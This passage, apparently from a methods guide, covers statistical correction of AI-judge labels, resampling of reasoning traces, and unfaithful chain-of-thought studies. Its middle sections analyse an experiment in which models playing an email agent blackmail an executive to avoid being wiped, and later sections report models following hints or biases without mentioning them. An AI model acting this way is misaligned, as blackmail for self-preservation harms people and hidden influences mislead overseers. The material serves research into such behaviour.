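The examples so far use invented error rates. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often real labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels from published social science, such as classifying the stance of a tweet. Eighteen language models labelled the same texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

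They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that each compare two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. They ran each comparison on the human labels and again on the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted an error when the two results differed in significance or direction. Comparing a path's share between two wordings of a question is the same kind of test.

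Labels from GPT-4o, the best model, led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference. They showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, missed 32% of the real differences, and reversed the direction of another 4%. Labels from the smallest models led to a wrong conclusion about half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

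The choice of model and prompt could produce almost any conclusion. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination found a significant one in 94% of cases. Where the labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. Even among the seven best models, at least one combination found a false difference in 70% of cases. A researcher who tries several judge prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result is therefore likely to find a difference even where none exists.

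Some of these disagreements are less serious than they seem, because a result that moves from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion. The error rate approached 70% near the 0.05 threshold, but errors were also common far from the threshold. The models also predate the current generation. Larger models made fewer errors, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's error rate by only 5 points.

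In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between human coders didn't predict a low error rate. Prompt style, such as including worked examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the statistical model explained.

Of the 21 remedies tested, human labels mattered most. Using only human labels, on 100 randomly chosen texts, reduced the false positive rate to around 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it back to between 30% and 38%. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels could hold false positives to about 5%, but their rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%. Using the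 human-labelled texts to pick the best model for each task lowered the error rate by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

Baumann and colleagues also recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. This prevents a researcher from picking a judge by its results, but if every judge is biased in the same direction, all the results will show the same wrong gap.

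### Correcting the labels with a random human sample

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's average error and then subtracts it. For an average such as a path share, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the simplest form. In terms of traces it is:

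corrected share = average judge label over all traces + average of (human label − judge label) over the human-labelled traces

Labels are 1 for path A and 0 otherwise. The method assumes nothing about how the judge errs, but people must label a random sample of the traces. Labelling just the short or interesting ones would measure the judge's error only on those.

Because each trace's final choice is known, a researcher can apply the formula separately to traces that end in X and traces that end in Y. Suppose the first example has 10,000 traces, 5,000 with each choice. The judge labels 59.8% of the X traces and 26.2% of the Y traces as path A. People then label 200 random traces from each group. If the sample is typical, they choose path A 4.2 percentage points more often than the judge among the X traces and 10.2 points less often among the Y traces. The corrected shares are 64% and 16%,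 or 3,200 and 800 traces. So 80% of the 4,000 traces on path A end in X, compared with 30% of the other 6,000, which restores the 50-point gap. The same steps would remove the false gap in the second example, since they measure the judge's error separately for each choice.

Estimates from a real sample of 200 will differ somewhat from these values. The corrected 95% interval for the share among X traces is about ±5.5 points, compared with ±6.7 points from the 200 human labels alone. Adding the judge's 5,000 labels therefore narrows the interval about as much as adding 90 human labels would. Among Y traces, the corrected interval is slightly wider than the human-only one (±5.3 points against ±5.1) because path A is rare there and the judge makes many mistakes by comparison.

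*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge's labels a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. A poor judge gets a low weight, so its labels do little harm to the estimate.

### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method for regressions. In one of its simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals computed from them without correction contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

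*Design-based supervised learning* first trains a small statistical model on the human-labelled texts to predict the human label from the judge's label and anything else the researcher knows about the text. For a trace, that could include its length, the prompt variant and the final choice. Each trace then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (human label − g)

Here g is the predicted label, R is 1 if a person labelled the trace and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the trace was chosen for human labelling. If people label one trace in 25, each difference between a human label and the prediction counts 25 times, because the labelled trace stands for itself and 24 similar traces that nobody checked. A trace with a prediction of 0.7 and a human label of 1 gets the value 0.7 + 25 × 0.3 = 8.2. This value makes no sense as a label for one trace, but the average over many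 traces is right. To avoid overfitting, the prediction for each trace comes from a model that wasn't trained on that trace.

The probability π can vary between traces, but it has to be known and above zero for each one. A researcher could send human readers half of the traces that appear to follow a rare path and 2% of the others, which gives more information about the rare path for the same amount of reading.

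### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge usually returns one label, even when it assigns two labels almost equal probability. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models to give every category a probability, then compared analyses that kept these probabilities with analyses that kept only the top label. They made nine comparisons, using three collections of texts (news sentences, online comments and protest reports).

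After correction with human labels, keeping the probabilities reduced the estimation error in all nine, by 3.4% to 20.8% with the simple form of correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with design-based supervised learning. Without correction, keeping them helped in only five. The judge could return "70% symmetry, 30% dominance" for a trace, and the human-labelled sample would correct for any systematic overconfidence.

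In their results on the protest reports, uncorrected labels gave a smaller typical error than design-based supervised learning for all three models. Correcting with 450 human labels added noise, which increased the error more than removing the bias reduced it. More human labels would reduce this noise. But a researcher without human labels can't tell whether the bias is small, and collecting more judge labels doesn't reduce it.

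### When the human labels are also wrong

These corrections assume the human labels are correct, although two people may well disagree about a trace. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of correction, in which ordinary coders label a random sample and an expert reviews a random part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the judge's.

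The expert can concentrate on cases where the coders disagree, but every case needs some chance of review, because two coders can agree on a wrong label. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia discussion comments, the method had 10–17% less error than one that used only the expert's labels, provided that the coders' labels were informative.

The correction treats the expert's label as right by definition. According to Chew and Williams, the target for subjective tasks is the label that their review procedure would assign. The correction therefore can't fix a code with no clear meaning. In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, for example, the two judges used different definitions of opponent modelling. With enough human labels, the correction would give the same share for both judges, but that share would depend on the human coders' definition. If the coders had no shared definition, the share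 would be an average over their individual ones.

The method also cannot repair a code whose definition includes the choice. Human coders who can see the final answer may also lean towards the matching label, and the correction would then reproduce that bias. They too should work from traces with the answer hidden where possible.

Low agreement between the judge and human annotators can mean that the judge applies a code badly or that the code is ill-defined. *BiasTrace* (2026), which codes reasoning traces for behaviours linked to social bias, reports kappas between judge and annotators of 0.64 to 0.84 for four codes and 0.30 to 0.46 for two others, and dropped two more that stayed below 0.3. If people agree with one another on a code with low judge agreement, the judge is mislabelling traces, and human labels can still measure the path. If people disagree too, the researcher has to rewrite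 the definition and label the sample again.

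## Resampling from points inside a trace

Even when every label is right, a table of labels and choices can't show whether an argument leads to a choice or only accompanies it. Resampling tests this more directly. The researcher cuts off one complete trace, the *base trace*, at a chosen sentence and has the model write the rest again many times. Each new continuation, including the final choice, is a *rollout*. The researcher then compares rollouts that start just after the sentence with rollouts that start just before it.

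### With and without one sentence

In an invented example, a model plays the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the twelfth sentence of its trace is "My twin will reason exactly as I do." A researcher draws 100 rollouts that continue from sentences 1 to 12, and 82 of them end in cooperation. Another 100 rollouts continue from only sentences 1 to 11, so the model writes a new twelfth sentence each time, and 55 of them end in cooperation.

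The 27-point difference understates the effect of the symmetry argument, because the model often generates the same argument again. Suppose 40 of the second 100 rollouts open with the argument in different words, and 33 of those cooperate. Of the other 60, 22 cooperate, or 37%. Compared with these 60, the original sentence raises cooperation by 45 points.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of whole-trace sampling. Both sets of rollouts share the first eleven sentences, so any lean towards cooperation in those sentences can't explain the difference between the sets. Sorting the rollouts by their new twelfth sentence doesn't bias the comparison either, because the question and the first twelve sentences fix the probabilities of everything that follows.

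### From tokens to sentences

The method was first applied to single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens that lead the rest of a text to a different conclusion. They prompted GPT-3.5, which is not a reasoning model, to work step by step. At each position in a base text, they took up to ten of the most likely tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then searched for sudden shifts in the distribution of final answers.

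In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Continuations sampled from points up to the 34th token most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. After the model wrote "Mia", the most common answer became Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but was born in a different year. Sudden shifts appeared in 63% of the texts on a task about joining the last letters of names, in 27–43% on four sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions, and in none on a task about coin flips. Each task had only 30 questions.

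Some forks were in places with no obvious meaning. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". A fork like this doesn't correspond to any reason that a researcher could code.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled 100 rollouts from the start of each sentence. They used a DeepSeek reasoning model and ten competition mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect base trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

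Earlier researchers often measured a sentence's importance by stopping the model after it and forcing an answer. This can mislead, as in one of the ten problems, where the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit's four bits start with a zero. In the thirteenth sentence it starts converting the number to decimal, and the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change, because the model has chosen the calculation but hasn't yet carried it out.

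The two measures also rank types of sentence differently. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers. In the resampling results, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. A second model showed the same pattern. Many calculations follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, so the model tended to write a calculation again after the researchers removed it.

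A sentence's wording is a poor guide to its effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem in which two sentences both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest looking for a mistake. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because the model then found a sign error.

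Du and colleagues took 50 rollouts at each step of traces by small Qwen models on mathematics problems. Few steps were consequential, meaning that they very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When judge models read the traces to pick out these steps, the better judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the data. A researcher who picks out a trace's decisive sentence by reading may therefore choose the wrong one, although decisions could differ from mathematics.

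In some traces, no single sentence is decisive. For the smallest model with reasoning on, 61% of traces had a better than even chance of reaching the correct answer at every point, including the start. With reasoning off, 24% did. In a decision task, a trace like this would mean that the prompt had largely settled the choice before the model wrote anything.

### Measuring the change with KL divergence

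With two options, the difference between two choice rates is enough to describe an effect. With more than two outcomes, researchers need a single number for how much the whole distribution changes, and many use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Bogdan and colleagues define a sentence's *counterfactual importance* as:

importance = sum over outcomes of P(outcome without the sentence) × ln [P(outcome without the sentence) / P(outcome with the sentence)]

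The "without" probabilities come only from rollouts that replace the sentence with one of a different meaning. The researchers count a replacement as different if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original sentence's embedding is below the median for all such pairs.

In the example above, cooperation is 82% with the symmetry sentence and 36.7% without it. The importance is 0.367 × ln(0.367/0.82) + 0.633 × ln(0.633/0.18), or about 0.50. Including the 40 rollouts that repeat the idea would lower it to 0.19. If removing the sentence had reduced cooperation only to 80%, the importance would have been 0.0013, and a fall to 79% would have given 0.0029.

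The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether a sentence makes a choice more or less likely. Because it can't be negative, sampling error also pushes the estimate above zero on average. The estimate is unreliable if only a few rollouts replace the sentence with a different idea; Bogdan and colleagues give fewer than ten as an example.

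### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a decision in *Thought Branches*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They adapted a scenario that Lynch and colleagues published at the AI company Anthropic in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a company's email. At 4:53 p.m., it reads that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that only he can stop the wipe. Other emails show that Johnson is having an affair.

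The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 base traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the responses into six outcomes: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, a professional appeal, and acceptance.

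GPT-4.1-mini also labelled the sentences in the traces. The main categories were assessing the situation, noting the urgency, identifying leverage over Kyle, planning, self-preservation, and carrying out the action. For example, "My primary goal is survival" counts as self-preservation, and a sentence proposing to threaten Kyle by email counts as planning.

Counterfactual importance was roughly equal across the categories. This could be because every kind of sentence matters about equally, or because the measure understates the importance of some sentences. It changes only the next sentence, and the model may state the removed idea again later. Rollouts meant to omit the idea would then contain it, and the two distributions would look more alike than they should.

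To find out how often this happens, Macar and colleagues measured each sentence's *resilience*. They cut the trace at the sentence, have the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace there and repeat the process. The score is the number of rounds before no close match appears. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest scores in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds, while planning sentences were harder to remove.

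Resilience doesn't measure influence, because a model could state an idea once and act on it, or repeat an idea that has no effect. So they also calculated a stricter score, *counterfactual++ importance*, which uses the same formula but keeps only the rollouts in which no sentence from the cut to the end of the trace resembles the removed one.

Self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on this measure of importance. If a model chose one of two options about 82% of the time, a score in that range would mean a change of two or three percentage points. Planning sentences scored higher. In a separate test, the researchers inserted self-preservation statements into traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed.

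### How far the null result reaches

In the abstract on the conference website, Macar and colleagues write that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". They are more careful in the paper's discussion section, where they call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is at work in these models, because they observed only text and the internal computation may differ from it. They still consider it suggestive, because a model that has to reason through a complex situation often needs to write its goals down.

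The cautious version is closer to what the experiment tested. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt. It may also leave a plan to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, which implies the motive without stating it. The experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence about the motive than about the statements.

The judge's instructions give the self-preservation label priority, so a planning sentence that emphasises survival counts as self-preservation. If plans influence the outcome, this rule should have raised the self-preservation score. The score was still very low, which makes the result more convincing.

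Repetition is a more serious problem. The stricter score bars the idea from the removed sentence onwards, but not from the text before it. If the claim that survival is paramount appears in sentences 5, 20 and 41, removing the third instance leaves the first two in place, and the score could well be low even if the three together mattered a great deal. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Intervening on one step at a time while leaving the rest of the trace intact gave negative results, which the paper attributes to redundancy, because the model can recover the correct answer from other steps. Resampling from the *first* sentence that expresses the idea would deal with this.

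A sentence's position also affects its importance score. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that models often settle on an answer well before the end of the trace. Any sentence after that point will score near zero, whatever its content. If self-preservation statements tend to come late, their average score could be low because of where they occur. Bogdan and colleagues limited this problem in their mathematics traces by analysing only the sentences before the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of rollouts. A comparison of categories in decision traces should do the same, or compare sentences at similar positions.

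### Starting only from traces that end in blackmail

Every base trace in the experiment ended in blackmail, which restricts the sentences the researchers could study. Suppose a model blackmails in 40% of runs that start from the prompt alone. Along a base trace that ends in blackmail, the blackmail rate in the rollouts starts at 40% and ends at 100%, so the changes from sentence to sentence add up to +60 points. Along a trace with any other ending, the rate ends at 0%, so the changes add up to −40 points. Averaged over all the traces the model writes, the total change is zero (0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0).

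A set of blackmail traces is bound to contain sentences that push towards blackmail and few that lead elsewhere, such as "I want to survive, so I should persuade the board of my value." The result for each sentence is still sound, because it comes from new rollouts, but the average for a category covers only the sentences that occur in blackmail traces. A researcher who wants the average effect of a kind of reasoning needs to draw base traces at random from all the runs.

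Each result also depends on the text before the sentence. The symmetry argument might raise cooperation by 45 points if the model has just set out the payoffs, but have no effect if it has already rejected the argument twice. Twenty base traces per model give some variety, but they all come from one prompt. Macar and colleagues name this as a limitation and describe the work as a proof of concept.

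### Keeping only rollouts in which the idea never returns

The stricter score selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention. This can bias the score, because whatever leads a model to repeat an idea may also affect its choice. The simpler score avoids this problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma example, 60 rollouts replaced the symmetry sentence with something else, and 22 of them ended in cooperation. Suppose the symmetry argument returns later in 30 of the 60, and that 20 of those 30 end in cooperation but only 2 of the other 30 do.

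| Rollouts | Cooperate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the original sentence | 82 of 100 | 82% |
| Different sentence in its place | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| … and the argument returns later | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| … and the argument never returns | 2 of 30 | 7% |

The stricter score compares 82% with 7%, which raises the importance from 0.50 to about 1.37. This may be the argument's true effect, which was partly hidden when the argument reappeared in the rollouts. Or the model may first drift towards cooperation for another reason and then add the symmetry argument to justify it. In that case, the rollouts without the argument would be the ones that never drifted, and they would end in defection even if the argument had no influence. The four rows of the table would look the same under either interpretation.

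This concern applies strongly to the planning sentences. A model can hardly send a blackmail email without having planned something like it, so rollouts that contain no such plan will rarely end in blackmail, whatever caused the decision. Planning also stood out only on the stricter score, while the simpler score, which doesn't select on later text, was roughly uniform. Macar and colleagues attribute this difference to removed ideas coming back. They may be right, but selection would also produce the difference.

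The self-preservation result is less vulnerable to selection bias. If traces that end in blackmail mention survival more often, then keeping only traces that never mention it should make sentences about survival look more important than they are, yet their importance score was close to zero. Selection could hide a real effect only if it favoured rollouts in which the model blackmails for other reasons, which seems less likely.

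The filter may also favour short rollouts, since a long rollout has more chances to include a similar sentence. Comparing the lengths of the kept and discarded rollouts would show whether it does.

A researcher can prevent an idea from returning without discarding whole rollouts. The model writes one sentence at a time, and whenever a new sentence expresses the idea, the researcher discards that sentence and samples another. Each decision to redraw depends only on the text so far, so every rollout reaches a final choice and counts in the result. This measures the effect of banning the idea. The method would require more sampling, and if the model keeps coming back to the idea, the replacements may be strained or may imply the idea in words the similarity check doesn't catch. For planning, the ban would also have to stop at the end of the trace, because a ban on threats in the final email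 would rule out blackmail by definition.

### On-policy and off-policy sentences

Researchers can also test whether adding a sentence, rather than removing one, changes the decision. Many earlier researchers wrote the added sentence themselves. Macar and colleagues call such an edit *off-policy*, meaning that the model would probably not have written the sentence at that point. An *on-policy* sentence is one the model could plausibly produce after the preceding text.

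They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences were meant to discourage the behaviour by raising an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models' traces, and other traces by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

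Off-policy sentences mostly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. On-policy sentences had considerably larger effects and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. The first comparison used the five most important positions in each trace, but randomly chosen positions gave similar results. The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately after each insertion:

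| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Researchers | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Same model, resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

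In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones, but changed their immediate plans only slightly more often. These figures cover about 128 characters after the insertion, so they can't show whether a new plan lasted. Many plan changes after off-policy sentences were probably short-lived, since the blackmail rate stayed about the same.

Sentences from another trace by the same model did no better than handwritten ones, so fitting the context seems to matter more than where the sentence came from. In one example, the trace raises the possibility that Jessica, the woman Kyle is seeing, has his passcode. The on-policy sentence "However, that's speculative" responds to that idea, and the trace moves on to writing to the board instead. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows a remark about who can start the wipe, where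 there is nothing to be unsure about, and the trace continues with Kyle's keycard.

The example also suggests that on-policy sentences may have larger effects partly because they are more specific. A researcher could separate the effect of specificity from that of being on-policy by writing off-policy sentences that are equally specific to the plan under discussion. Macar and colleagues came close to this when they gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write insertions, which also had less effect than resampled sentences.

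The advantage of on-policy sentences may be limited to decisions. On mathematics problems, models ignored 32.3% of the on-policy sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. The handwritten sentences also changed the immediate plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). A correction to a calculation can make sense almost anywhere in a solution, whereas a doubt about a plan has to fit that plan.

On-policy sampling also has a practical limit. If the model never raises an ethical concern at a given point, even in thousands of attempts, the researcher can only insert one from outside. This affects the test proposed earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma, which adds the dominance argument after the opening of every trace. The model may almost never produce that argument itself after openings that lean strongly towards cooperation, and those openings matter most for the test.

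### Recovery from edited traces

Research on how models handle damaged traces helps make sense of the weak effects of inserted text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic questions that all nine had answered correctly. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits, such as inserting a false fact, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph or the start of reasoning about another topic. The model then continued each edited trace eight times.

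In most conditions, the models still reached the correct answer in more than half of the continuations for nearly every question. Larger models recovered better, and early edits did more damage. The trace could change a lot even when the answer stayed the same. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the traces more than three times as long on average.

Expressions of doubt seem to help the models recover from edits. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences express doubt. The share jumped after most edits, as models wrote things like "Wait, hold on", and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after the edit improved recovery on the logic questions. The gain was about 20 percentage points when the researchers had inserted unrelated reasoning early in the trace.

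Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the trace up to the cut while keeping its content, only 7.6% of the following sentences expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The paraphrase had removed much of the original hedging, and the models continued in the same confident style. Rewording an argument before putting it back into a trace may therefore change the outcome by changing the argument's tone.

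Macar and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that off-policy text triggers this kind of error correction, and that the model treats the text as irrelevant or as someone else's. The second claim has less support. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that models were only slightly able to detect edits to their traces, and did about as well with other models' traces as with their own. A model may still disregard a sentence that doesn't fit, even if it doesn't recognize the sentence as an edit.

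The results on recovery come from questions with correct answers, where a model can recalculate and discover that an inserted fact is false. A model deciding whether to blackmail or cooperate can't check its reasoning this way, so it could be easier to divert. Off-policy sentences had small effects on blackmail decisions, which suggests otherwise, but this evidence comes from only two closely related scenarios.

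All this makes it hard to interpret a handwritten edit that has no effect. Suppose a researcher corrects Gemini's miscalculated match length from four rounds to 1.33, as suggested earlier, and Gemini still cooperates. It might have ignored the correction or calculated four again. A better test would be to have the model redo the calculation many times from the preceding sentence and compare the continuations that get 1.33 with those that get four. Reading some of them would show whether the model uses the number it has just calculated.

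## Influences that the traces do not mention

The methods described so far rely on what the traces contain, so they can miss influences that the traces do not mention. In Foster's games, the order of the options largely determined Nemotron's choices when it played as Column, but a table of its stated reasons would include "arbitrary" and leave out the order. Researchers call a trace *unfaithful* if it leaves out or misstates something that influenced the choice.

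Sampling a single prompt variant can't reveal an influence that the traces don't mention, because the influence is the same in every run. The researcher has to change the suspected influence and sample again. For example, a different name on a résumé might make a model discuss the candidate's seniority more often. The share of traces that follow each reasoning path would then change, even though no trace mentions the name. If the shares stay the same but the choices still differ, the name is affecting the choices through something that the path labels don't capture.

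### How often reasoning models leave out a hint

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. The researcher keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and counts how many of those traces acknowledge the hint. Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers.

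In Young's 10,276 cases where a text hint changed the answer, a Claude Sonnet 4 judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint and on how Young labelled the traces:

| What the hint says | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
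| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the last column, Young counted every trace that matched a keyword pattern, such as a reference to the professor's belief, and sent the rest to three judge models. The Claude judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Nearly all the traces in the second row therefore mention the professor, but only about half describe the answer as relying on him.

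Some of these omissions may not be real. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature 0. Any change to a prompt can lead to a different trace, so some models probably switched answers for unrelated reasons and had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, and he thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit.

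In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. A study that codes only final explanations would miss most of the acknowledgements.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) corrects for chance switches by subtracting a no-hint baseline from the rate at which models follow a hint without mentioning it. For simple hints, the difference was positive in all eleven models, but about ten times as large in some as in others. For complex hints, which a model must work out before using, little of the hint-following went unmentioned. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with a difference of 17 percentage points. Models may therefore leave out an influence more easily when they can use it without writing out any work.

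### Incomplete and misleading traces

A trace can omit an influence and still describe real reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a written trace has to compress the model's computation, so many traces that omit an influence are incomplete rather than false. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces that followed a hint would mention that hint.

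With a professor's hint, this probability approached 90% for a small Gemma model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. More samples made little difference for these models when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. None of the three is a reasoning model. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise in probability with more samples as evidence of incomplete reporting.

But the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions it. If 10% of a model's traces mention the hint, this probability is 81% at k = 16, whatever the reason the other 90% omit it. The proportion of traces that mention the hint is easier to interpret. Their judge also had a precision of only 36%, so most of the traces it labelled as mentioning the hint did not mention it, according to the manual labels.

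### Unmentioned influences on ordinary decisions

Models also leave out influences that researchers did not deliberately add. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt. It includes a case where a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and the reasoning showed no sign of this.

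*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for influences on decisions about people that the traces do not mention. A language model reads some applications and proposes details that might matter, such as the applicant's religion. For each detail, it writes two versions of each application that differ in that detail. The studied model decides on both, and a statistical test compares how often the decision changes in each direction.

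Across 2,500 pairs of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, Claude treated the applicant's debt as decisive in one version but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A code for "discusses debt" would apply to both traces and miss this difference.

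The team tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, the effects that the traces did not mention were about 3 to 5 points, and they favoured female candidates and candidates with names associated with Black Americans. When the researchers told a model to hide a bias from its reasoning, the search found 85% of the hidden biases. The search can miss details that the first model doesn't propose. A rewritten application may also differ in more than the intended detail, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed details for this reason.

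Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to find influences that its traces omit. Blandfort and colleagues found that short cues shifted choice rates by 12 to 18 points on average, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. After the models had chosen, the researchers asked them about the cue. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue and denied that it had any effect. Some of these denials may be correct for that trial, since a 15-point shift may change only 15 choices in 100.

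### Moving a silent trace to a prompt without the hint

These studies show that models leave influences out of their traces, but they don't show how an influence reaches the answer. Macar and colleagues studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, using general knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a misleading one, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The researchers kept 40 questions where the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

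They then cut the trace after its first sentence, placed that sentence under the same question without the hint, and drew 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. With no hint in the prompt, any increase in the hinted answer above its usual rate must come from the transplanted text.

The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the trace. Without the hint, the model did not immediately reject the transplanted reasoning, so the bias in each step must have been subtle. The hint also made the model reconsider less often, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often across all the traces.

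Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. A reasoning model makes many small decisions as it writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step. The hint biases many of these decisions, so a reader looking for one false sentence may not find it.

As with the blackmail traces, selecting traces by their outcome explains part of the rise, because each curve had to end near 100%. A trace written without a hint that ended in the same wrong answer would also produce a rising curve. The hint may have had no effect on some of the selected traces. If a hint raises an answer's share from 20% to 40%, about half of the traces with that answer could have occurred without it. Comparing the curves with those from unhinted traces that reach the same answer would show whether the gradual rise is specific to hints.

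To measure how much of the hint's effect passes through the text, a researcher should transplant a random sample of the hinted traces, whatever answers they reach. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) keeps the original selection, using 40 silent traces that end in a misleading answer. It cuts each trace every four sentences, draws 30 rollouts per cut, and records where the probability of that answer first reaches 50%. This position makes traces of different lengths easy to compare.

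### Direct and indirect effects

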